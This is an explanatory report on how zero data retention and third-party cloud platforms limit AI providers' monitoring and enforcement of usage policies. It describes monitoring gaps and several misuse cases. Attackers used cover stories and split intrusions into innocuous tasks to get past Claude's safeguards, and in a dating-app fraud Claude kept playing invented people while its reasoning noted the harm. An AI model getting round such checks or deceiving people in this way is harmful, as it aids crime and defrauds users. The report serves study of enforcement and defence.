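# How zero data retention and third-party platforms limit the enforcement of AI usage policies

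## What a provider can see of a request, and what enforcement needs

Companies that train large AI models publish usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with a model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, write these rules into their contracts, so businesses that build products on their models must follow them. To enforce the rules, a company first has to detect violations, which it does largely by monitoring the prompts people send and the answers the model returns.

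Two commercial arrangements limit what a provider can see of a request. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the company that runs the model discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request. Many customers in regulated industries found it difficult to use models that come with data retention, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. When a model is sold through a cloud platform, a company other than its developer may run the model and hold whatever records exist.

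The misuse ranges from fraud to planned violence, but some of the strictest controls concern offensive cyber operations and biological and chemical weapons. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company rates its GPT-6 Cyber model as Critical for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, so it adds automated safeguards. OpenAI may also cut off end users whose requests look like risky biological or chemical work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

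### The path of a single request

For example, a software company might sell a coding assistant built on someone else's model. An engineer at a bank pastes a suspicious file into the assistant and asks what the code does. The engineer is the end user, and the software company is the customer because it holds the account through which the request reaches the model.

The text first reaches the customer's servers, where the customer can read it. The customer adds its instructions to the model, and often earlier parts of the conversation, then forwards everything. It knows the engineer's login and probably the employer, and it can store everything for as long as its contracts allow. Apart from the bank, it is usually the only party that has both the text and the engineer's identity, so it is best placed to police its users. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for ensuring that their users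 follow its policies. Anthropic suggests that customers set up their own human review and restrict or remove users with high violation rates, though customers can ignore that suggestion.

Requests may pass through other companies on their way to the model. Some products send them through a gateway, a service that forwards traffic to several developers' models, such as the one covered in Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to OpenAI's regional endpoints in the United States and Europe. These intermediaries briefly handle readable text, even if they store none of it.

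If the customer buys directly from the model developer, the request reaches the developer's servers with a key that identifies the customer's account. The developer can read the text and, unless the contract forbids it, store it. It knows the software company but not the engineer. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable string made by hashing (irreversibly scrambling) the end user's e-mail address or username. The developer can then tell that two requests came from the same person without learning who the person is. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a comparable record, which can stand for an end user or for a company that the customer serves.

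What the developer can see changes if the customer buys the same model through a platform operator, a company that serves another company's model on its own infrastructure. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's model into accounts that only AWS operates. The developer cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or answers in them. AWS knows the cloud account and its contact address, which in the example again belong to the software company, since the bank's engineer has no AWS account for this purpose. AWS describes Bedrock as a "zero operator access" service, in which its own staff do not ordinarily see content either, although AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions for certain models and for child sexual abuse material.

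A developer can sometimes still reach the records when a customer buys through a cloud company. Anthropic's *API and data retention* separates the channels by who acts as data processor, the party that handles the data on the customer's behalf. The cloud company is the processor on Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, while Anthropic is the processor on Claude Platform on AWS, the Anthropic-managed version at Google, and Microsoft Foundry. Two customers who both say they use "Claude on AWS" may therefore have different companies processing their data.

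The answer travels back by the same route, and each party that could read the question can also read the answer. Many products stream the answer, showing the words as the model produces them. OpenAI sometimes delays a stream while it runs additional checks, and if a check fails, the end user gets nothing. Its cybersecurity checks can also interrupt a stream midway, by which point the end user may already have the first part of the answer.

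### Processing, storage, human review and training

To answer the engineer's question, the provider's machines have to hold the text in memory in readable form. No ordinary privacy setting removes this step. What the provider does with the text afterwards depends on three promises, about storage, human review and training, which customers often confuse.

ZDR is a promise about storage. Anthropic defines it as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" (on disk or another lasting medium) after it has returned the response. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) contains much the same commitment, and adds that OpenAI's staff cannot review the content and that the company does not train on it unless the customer opts in. Other arrangements include only some of these commitments.

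A provider that doesn't train on customer data may still store it. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call its models, unless the customer agrees. But by default it keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs, along with results derived from them, such as classifier scores. A customer who has read only the training promise may wrongly conclude that OpenAI stores nothing.

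A provider may store text without anyone reading it. On Bedrock, one setting lets AWS retain traffic, and another also lets its staff review it. AWS's *Data retention* includes a ready-made rule for organisations that accept retention but refuse staff review. In one arrangement, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it.

Providers can store application state as well as abuse monitoring logs. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation. OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring setting excludes customer content from the abuse logs but leaves the features that save state available. Under Anthropic's ZDR, a customer can still use features that store data, such as batch processing, but the arrangement doesn't cover that data.

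ZDR also has exceptions that customers don't choose. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them. Anthropic's exception is much wider. If its automated systems flag a chat or session, it may retain the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. Under OpenAI's August 2026 description, staff get no access to flagged text. The evidence available after a violation under ZDR therefore depends on the provider, and a customer has to read the contract to know what it includes.

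These promises mostly don't cover metadata, which includes account details, billing records, usage statistics and, where the customer sends them, end-user identifiers. OpenAI calls such data "system data" and treats it separately from customer content. Anthropic keeps the profile data that customers send about their end users until the customer deletes it. A provider under ZDR may therefore know who sent requests, how many and when, without having a copy of their content.

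### The steps of enforcement

The fullest example of enforcement is ChatGPT, where OpenAI deals directly with end users and holds their conversations. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems detect possible violations, trained staff review them, and OpenAI can ban the user. The ban can extend to the person's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Enforcement for a business customer follows a similar sequence, but each step depends on different information.

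A provider can often detect violations while a request is running. A real-time classifier scores the text for signs of a violation and needs no stored copy. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, such matches led to 12,614 of the 15,079 child abuse reports that the company sent to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026.

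OpenAI and Anthropic still run real-time classifiers under ZDR. OpenAI runs automated checks on each interaction, and Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged ZDR traffic, which requires screening that traffic. ZDR has no standard definition, so another developer could write its terms so that monitoring stops as well. A check on a single interaction cannot compare today's request with last week's, and Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts.

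Blocking has to happen in real time, before the answer goes out. ZDR can make a provider stricter at this stage. When suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend an organisation's access, with or without ZDR. For ZDR organisations, it also rejects individual requests that look suspicious, probably because it cannot review the text later and has to decide immediately. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks will occasionally flag legitimate security research, which burdens defenders.

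Attribution, the linking of a request to an account or a person, needs only metadata. How precise it is depends on the customer. If the software company in the example sends no safety identifiers and one of its users attempts an attack, OpenAI may suspend the whole company, which would also cut off the bank engineer. If the company does send identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only that user. This works only if the company keeps the user from signing up again under another name, as OpenAI asks its customers to do.

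The text of a conversation matters most during an investigation. A bank's analyst and a criminal may ask the same question about the same malicious file, and reviewers tell them apart by the rest of the conversation and the pattern of earlier ones. OpenAI's reviewers for ChatGPT look at both. Under OpenAI's zero data retention terms, its staff receive only a limited signal about the type of activity, and any further detail has to come from the customer. On Bedrock, AWS may e-mail the account holder to ask about the use, and it may suspend a customer who does not reply.

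AWS reviews stored content only where the model's developer requires it, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5. It is unclear how far AWS has put this review into practice. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, updated in October 2026, lists Bedrock as not yet supporting human review of automated safety flags, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's own description.

A provider can warn or suspend a customer using only a running count of flags and a contact address. With GPT-5, OpenAI emails a warning to an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, and ends its access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Anthropic also bases its warnings to API customers on account-wide thresholds. OpenAI applies thresholds in its cyber checks even to organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), so it must keep some record of the flags for longer than it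 keeps the requests.

When a customer appeals a ban, the provider has to check again what the text said. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The bans include breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, so the total doesn't measure dangerous misuse. But roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, enough that a fair hearing matters. Under zero data retention, the provider may have no text to check, and the customer can show what it said only by handing over its own copy.

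A report to the authorities usually needs both content and identity. For child abuse images, the companies keep the evidence even under ZDR. For a suspected weapons or hacking case under OpenAI's ZDR terms, OpenAI could pass on an account name and the flag's category, but the police would have to get the text from the customer.

The table sets these steps against four arrangements. Its cloud columns follow Bedrock, where the developer receives no content; other platforms can differ.

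| Step | Direct access with logs | Direct access with ZDR | Cloud platform with logs | Cloud platform with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developer checks each request and can search stored traffic for patterns | Developer checks each request; little beyond flags and metadata remains for comparison | Platform operator can check each request and analyse stored traffic | Platform operator can check each request only |
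| Block | In real time | In real time, sometimes more strictly | In real time | In real time |
| Attribute | Developer knows the customer, and the end user by identifier if the customer sends one | Same as with logs | Platform operator knows the cloud account | Same as with logs |
| Investigate | Developer's staff can read stored content | Flags, metadata and what the customer shares; some terms let the developer keep flagged content | Platform operator's staff can read stored content if the model's terms provide for it | Metadata and the customer's answers to questions |
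| Warn or suspend | Developer | Developer, on a count of flags | Platform operator | Platform operator |
| Hear an appeal | Developer can check its own record | Developer largely depends on the customer's copy | Platform operator can check its record where its staff may read it | Platform operator depends on the customer's copy |
| Report to authorities | Developer, with content | Developer, with flagged child abuse images; otherwise mostly metadata | Platform operator, with stored content where its staff may read it | Platform operator, with flagged child abuse images; otherwise metadata |

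In the cloud columns, the developer wrote the usage policy but has almost no part in enforcing it. An organisation that loses its account with the developer could open one with a platform operator and use the same model, and the developer might never find out unless the two companies exchange names. Anthropic has partly addressed this for security professionals who want its less restricted cyber access. An applicant who uses Claude through AWS, Google or Microsoft has to link that cloud account to an Anthropic account and prove control of it.

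## 2023 to 2025: thirty-day logs, approved exemptions and sale through clouds

Until 1 March 2023, a company that wanted to build an app on OpenAI's API had to describe its idea on a form and wait for approval. OpenAI then replaced this review with a largely automated system. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI would let apps launch, then monitor their traffic and investigate those that looked problematic. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of apps under the old review, and that its monitoring had improved significantly within a year.

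On the same day, OpenAI promised not to train on API data by default and limited storage to 30 days, with stricter options "depending on user needs". TechCrunch presented these changes as a response to app makers' privacy concerns. But OpenAI also needed the stored traffic for enforcement, because it no longer checked apps in advance and had to investigate them afterwards.

OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) capped the storage of personal data sent through the API at 30 days unless the law required longer, and listed abuse and safety monitoring among the reasons for processing it. Thirty days is still the default in late 2026, but OpenAI's terms now also let it keep logs longer where reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

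### Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention

OpenAI offers two exemptions from its abuse monitoring logs, Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR. Both keep prompts and answers out of the logs on every endpoint (an API address for one kind of task), but they differ in what happens to application state.

With Modified Abuse Monitoring, the software company from the earlier example can still have OpenAI save the engineer's conversation so that the engineer can continue it the next day. The Responses endpoint, one of the two main endpoints for generating text, saves this data for at least 30 days by default. With ZDR, OpenAI treats the storage setting on both endpoints as off, even if a request turns it on. The software company must then save the conversation itself and resend the earlier parts with each new question.

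ZDR does not disable the endpoints that need storage. A customer who uses one of them leaves data on OpenAI's systems despite having ZDR:

| Feature | What OpenAI may store under ZDR |
|---|---|
| Text generation | No saved conversation, but encrypted cache data for up to 24 hours, audio output for one hour, and answers produced in the background for about ten minutes |
| Embeddings (numerical representations of text), transcription, text-to-speech | No application state |
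| Uploaded files, batch jobs, fine-tuning jobs, evaluations | Data stays until the customer deletes it |
| Saved conversations, assistants, agents | Data stays until the customer deletes it |

ZDR also binds only OpenAI. If the model calls an outside tool during a request, the company that runs the tool follows its own rules and can keep whatever it receives.

Both exemptions need OpenAI's prior approval, and an approved organisation can set them separately for each project. A company might use ZDR for a product it sells to hospitals and keep ordinary logs for its internal tools. OpenAI also requires customers to have an exemption if they want their data stored in a region outside the United States, such as Japan or Australia. A customer who only needs local storage is therefore exempted from ordinary logging even if it had no objection to it.

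Both exemptions were still available in late 2026, but by then OpenAI had added other retention categories and reserved the right to withdraw the exemptions for particular models.

### The exception for child abuse images

Neither exemption covers images that OpenAI's scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. *Reporting requirements of providers* (U.S. Code, 2022) requires online providers to report such material as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. The *REPORT Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), which became law on 7 May 2024, requires them to preserve the contents of a report for one year.

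According to OpenAI's child safety figures, the company's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children can include the image itself and information about the user and the victim. OpenAI could not file such a report about an image it had already discarded.

OpenAI looks for this material by hash matching against known images from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a child protection organisation. It also uses a Thorn classifier to look for images that nobody has catalogued yet. When OpenAI confirms a case, it reports the material and bans the account immediately.

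The exception works because a single image can be enough to establish the violation. But to judge a question about malicious code, reviewers often need to see the user's earlier requests. A similar exception for cyberattacks would make OpenAI keep many legitimate requests to catch a few harmful ones, and many of the legitimate ones would come from security teams with confidential material.

The exception covers only images, so if a user of a ZDR product asks for abusive material in writing, OpenAI has no stored prompt to attach to a report. OpenAI wrote in a letter to a US senator that it checks image uploads against fingerprints from Take It Down, a programme run by the National Center, but that customers who meet "stringent requirements" can be exempted.

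### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud under its own monitoring rules, which at first resembled OpenAI's. According to the June 2023 version of its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff could read them only if the monitoring system had flagged them. OpenAI had no access to this data.

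By July 2025, Microsoft described a process with several stages for detecting and handling abuse. Classifiers label harmful prompts and answers by category and severity. Other software then looks for patterns in a customer's use, such as frequent severe flags or repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards, known as jailbreaks. Microsoft may sample the suspicious traffic for another check, usually by an AI model. Its employees review the sample if the automated check is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

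The AI reviewers first appeared in Microsoft's documentation in November 2024, and they reduced the need for storage. According to Microsoft, the automated review does not store the text it checks. The company still keeps a separate data store for human review, but the May 2026 version of its privacy page no longer gives a 30-day figure.

Azure's exemption is called modified abuse monitoring, almost the same name as OpenAI's. It ends storage and human review, but automated review can continue while a request is running. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. If the automated review finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Customers can check in their Azure account settings that logging is off.

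Microsoft has changed its published conditions for this exemption. In 2023, it described the exemption as an option for sensitive or regulated data where misuse was unlikely. The July 2025 description omitted the likelihood of misuse. In June 2026, Microsoft offered the exemption only to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and warned that some advanced models might have stricter criteria. Microsoft may still ask about misuse when a customer applies, but its published conditions now concern the customer's relationship with the company more than the risk of the planned use.

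Amazon Bedrock stored less data from the start. AWS does not ordinarily keep prompts and answers or pass them to the model developers. AWS automatically checks for violations of its own terms and the model developers' policies. Like OpenAI, it makes customers responsible for what their end users do. This approach still applies to many models in late 2026, but AWS has added retention rules for certain models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

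Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity that needs investigation. It may keep the logs for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Google does not encrypt these logs with the customer's own keys, so the customer cannot use its keys to block access. The storage period is three times as long as OpenAI's, but Google collects much less. Because logging starts only after the detection, investigators may have little record of earlier activity.

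Google's exemption also differs in that customers don't have to apply for it. Those with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract separate from Google's standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default. If most signatories are large organisations, as is usual for such contracts, Google has the least evidence about some of its biggest accounts. In late 2026, these rules still covered every model except those in two newer categories, which have their own logging rules.

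| Service | Ordinary storage for abuse monitoring | Exemption | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | All prompts and answers for up to 30 days, since March 2023 | Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, with approval | Still available, with newer categories alongside |
| Azure OpenAI | All prompts and answers for up to 30 days in 2023; later, a store for human review | Modified abuse monitoring, with approval | Still available, possibly on stricter terms for advanced models |
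| Amazon Bedrock | None, apart from flagged child abuse images | Not needed | Still applies to models without their own retention rule |
| Google Cloud | Prompts after a classifier flag, for up to 90 days | Automatic under a Master Agreement | Still applies outside two newer model categories |

### What customers gained and what they took on

The exemptions let organisations use AI models with information they could not easily show to an outsider, such as a hospital's patient records, a law firm's client files or a bank's account data. Microsoft recognised in 2023 that some customers might have no right to let it process such data for abuse detection, because of regulations or their own internal policies.

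Providers have tied confidentiality closely to retention in their rules for health data. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) prohibited customers from sending health information protected by US law unless they had signed a separate healthcare agreement. OpenAI still limits what such an agreement covers. For example, it includes web search only if the search has no live internet access and the customer uses a ZDR project within a ZDR organisation.

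In return, OpenAI makes exempt customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires of them. Customers already had much of this responsibility under the 2023 business terms, which made them responsible for all activity under their accounts, including that of their end users. If a third party sued OpenAI because a customer had broken the rules, the customer also had to cover the cost.

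The exemption therefore changed the customer's practical role more than its legal one. When OpenAI keeps ordinary logs, it might find an abusive user whom the customer missed. Under the exemption, the customer may hold the only copy of a conversation, and if it deletes that copy, nobody can reconstruct what happened. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends that customers link every upload to a user, attach safety identifiers to their requests and give users a visible way to report harmful content. Customers that do all of this can find and remove abusers without OpenAI's help, while others may never notice the abuse.

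OpenAI could still enforce its policies against ZDR customers in several ways. It could refuse the exemption or block individual requests as they came in. The 2023 business terms also let it suspend a customer or a single end user over a credible risk of harm or over repeated or material violations. But if OpenAI learned of a new method of misuse, it could not search the past month's requests from ZDR customers for earlier cases.

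In effect, ZDR brought back the kind of advance vetting that OpenAI had dropped in March 2023, when it stopped approving apps because it could monitor them after launch. OpenAI could monitor exempt customers much less, so it had to decide in advance whom to trust. This works fairly well for a hospital whose own staff use the model, since the hospital knows them and can discipline them. It works less well for a software company that sells to thousands of strangers, because OpenAI approves the company but the misuse is more likely to come from one of its users.

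On Azure, Microsoft rather than OpenAI decided which customers could use the models without human review. OpenAI could influence those decisions only through its agreements with Microsoft.

### The 2025 preservation order

A copyright case soon showed that a 30-day limit was less certain than customers had assumed. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve data it would normally have deleted. According to The Decoder, the newspaper argued that the data might contain evidence for its case. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and asked the judge to reconsider.

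The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including chats that users had deleted. It also covered the API, except for customers using ZDR endpoints. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company had never stored those customers' prompts and answers, so it had nothing to preserve. OpenAI does store conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, but the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order did not apply to them.

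OpenAI did not list Modified Abuse Monitoring among the exemptions. A customer with that setting had no prompts in the abuse logs but could still have conversations stored on OpenAI's servers, the kind of data a court could order OpenAI to keep. The choice between this setting and zero data retention now affected whether a customer's data could end up in a lawsuit between other parties, as well as which features the customer could use.

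The extra storage reduced customers' privacy somewhat but did not help OpenAI detect misuse or enforce its usage policies. OpenAI kept the preserved data in a separate system, where a small legal and security team could use it only to meet legal obligations.

OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025). The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September. In October, OpenAI said it still held a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because The New York Times continued to demand it. OpenAI had not yet handed over this data.

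OpenAI's contracts allowed longer storage where the law required it, so the company had not broken them. The order made that clause matter to customers who had probably never thought about it. The programmer Simon Willison called the order a massive competitive disadvantage for OpenAI and thought paying API customers might switch to providers whose retention promises no court had overridden. TechRepublic reported that organisations were rushing to sign ZDR agreements but gave no figures.

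For a customer worried about lawsuits, ZDR now had an advantage over better security or stricter access rules, because a provider may still have to preserve stored data for a court even if it keeps that data safe from hackers and its own staff. By August 2026, Anthropic was writing about customers "who have come to expect zero retention", in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expected those customers to dislike its plan to store traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, the same period that OpenAI had introduced in 2023 as a privacy improvement.

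## 2025 to early 2026: misuse that shows only across many requests

While OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve its customers' data, Anthropic was publishing cases in which it had used such data to expose criminals and spies. Many of the requests looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic's investigators recognised the misuse by reviewing everything an account had done, or hundreds of accounts together.

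### The extortion campaign of 2025

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), a criminal used Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool, which can run commands on a computer as well as write programs. The campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The ransom demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

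The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with the cover story that the user was testing companies' network security under official support contracts. Professional testers make similar requests and work legally with the owner's permission. Over the whole campaign, though, the same user scanned thousands of remote-access systems, extracted patient records and bank details, and had Claude work out how much to demand from each victim. That last request should look suspicious even on its own, so the campaign is weaker evidence for cross-request detection than the espionage case that followed it.

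Anthropic seems to have found the extortionist through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts look for suspicious activity that no automated system has flagged. It says it found "the first case" in its report this way, and that case is apparently the extortionist's. Its analysts found a Chinese group in the same way, after a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. Anthropic then built automated detection for both kinds of activity.

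Analysts can only search traffic that someone has kept. If they had found the Vietnamese campaign in its ninth month and the log went back 30 days, they could have read about a ninth of it, plus any older traffic the company had kept because a classifier flagged it. Under ZDR, they would have had only the flagged traffic and the metadata.

Other cases in the same report required much less evidence. On 22 October 2024, a North Korean group that spreads malware created four accounts. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before they had sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the others. The group had used internet addresses and domains that outside researchers had already published. A developer can check accounts against published addresses and domains under ZDR, because the check involves no customer content.

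Anthropic also found North Koreans who held remote programming jobs under false identities and used Claude to do the work. About 61% of their activity was front-end development, which means building the visible parts of websites and apps. Reading the requests would have done little to identify these workers, because an honest programmer could have sent nearly all of the same requests. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and information that other organisations shared privately.

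### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group and calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

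The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude without revealing their larger purpose. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

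Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. The company does not say which threshold the group crossed or how long the group had been active by then. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and coordinated with the authorities.

Some of the evidence would have been available under ZDR. Anthropic inferred the degree of automation from the number and speed of the requests, and from the large difference between the amounts of data going in and text coming out. A developer can measure all of this without keeping any text. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the usage logs also showed that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared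 to stop for a Chinese holiday.

But Anthropic could not have learned whom to warn from working hours and data volumes. The text contained the names of the targets, the stolen passwords and the progress of each break-in. Claude had also kept running notes for the attackers on the systems and passwords it had found, so an investigator who could read the traffic had a summary of the attack.

Speed is also a weaker signal than Anthropic first suggested. Anthropic originally announced that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. A busy business customer could easily make several requests per second, although thousands per second would stand out on almost any account.

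A list of GTG-1002's methods would not have identified it as exceptional either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and sorted the activity using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about 30 too. The group stood out because it chained the techniques into one largely automated operation, which a check on separate requests does not measure.

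### What outsiders made of GTG-1002

Outside researchers mostly questioned how much Claude had done on its own and whether it mattered. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get AI models to cooperate so much more than everyone else could. The article added that few of the attacks had succeeded and that the group had relied on existing open-source tools. Klein himself told CyberScoop that building the attack software had taken intensive human work, and that people had reviewed Claude's results before it moved to the next step.

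Outsiders could not check the most important claim for enforcing usage policies, that each task looked legitimate on its own, because Anthropic did not publish the prompts. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report lacked even indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such indicators privately with companies and research labs that had agreements with it.

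Anthropic is also the main source for the attribution to China. MITRE attributes the campaign to a group likely linked to China, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's account and may not reflect any separate evidence. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

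### Violations without a harmful request

A very good classifier might have noticed something odd about a single task in the espionage case, but in other cases no single request looked unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

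| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and technical infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

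In Anthropic's example of the prompts involved, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, base its conclusions on real data and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of honest customers might make the same request. The violation became apparent only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting one narrow ability.

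The companies reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. The resellers mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, replaced accounts that Anthropic banned, and spread the traffic over Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms. Where a platform operator keeps the records, neither the operator nor Anthropic can see the whole pattern alone. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI developers.

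ZDR would have hampered this investigation less than the one into GTG-1002, because Anthropic identified the companies mainly from IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata. It would have been harder to show what the accounts were doing, because that evidence came from the structure and subject of the prompts.

Anthropic says that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms and corroborated some of the attributions. It did not name the partners or publish the underlying records, so readers can check the logic of its account but not the numbers. Anthropic also had reasons to make the accusation, since the three companies are its competitors and its article used the cases to argue for US export controls on chips.

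Copying continued on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At its peak, that campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding its customers' questions to Claude and saving some of the answers for training. In one ten-day span, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. Real customers had written these questions, so even a careful reader would have taken most of them for genuine use.

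Fraud can be just as hard to detect. The same report covers a network of dating apps in which Claude played invented people, about three for every real person. It sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and users had to pay to keep chatting. The operator's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible within any exchange. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the harm, but the answer stayed in character. Even a complete stored conversation would usually have looked acceptable, so investigators had to connect it with the operator's other accounts and with the apps themselves.

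### Stolen keys

In all these cases, the misuse came from people who controlled the accounts. But anyone who steals a customer's API key can send requests in the customer's name. Anthropic describes a criminal market in stolen keys, which thieves can sell or use to run their own work at the owner's expense while hiding behind the owner's identity.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and their software suppliers. The activist searched public software packages for keys that their owners had exposed by mistake, then rotated between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. The activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked.

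Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking group took keys from an AI company's testing system and switched its attacks to them. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never gained access. According to Anthropic, the thieves took the keys from customers' systems in every case and did not break into Anthropic's.

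A stolen key undermines several of the enforcement steps described earlier. The developer attributes the attacker's requests to the organisation that owns the key, which has done nothing wrong. Suspending the account stops the attacker but also shuts down the owner's product. Identifiers for individual end users may not help, since an attacker who calls the API directly can omit them or make them up. An emailed warning may help more here than in other cases, because the owner probably doesn't know about the theft and can replace the key.

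ZDR makes the misuse of stolen keys especially hard to investigate. A ZDR customer can normally keep its own copy of every conversation, but an attacker with a stolen key sends requests straight to the developer, so the customer's servers never record them. If the developer's classifiers flag nothing, neither company has the text. The customer can see unexplained charges on its bill but cannot find out what the attacker did with the model.

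### How weak signals add up

Seeing many requests from an account helps reveal misuse partly because weak evidence accumulates. As an invented example, suppose that one account in 100,000 is malicious and sends only requests of a kind that attackers send twice as often as honest users. Before any request arrives, the odds that a given account is malicious are 1 to 99,999. Each independent request of this kind doubles the odds, so after *n* requests they are 2ⁿ to 99,999.

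| Requests seen | Odds that the account is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 to 50,000 |
| 10 | About 1 to 98 |
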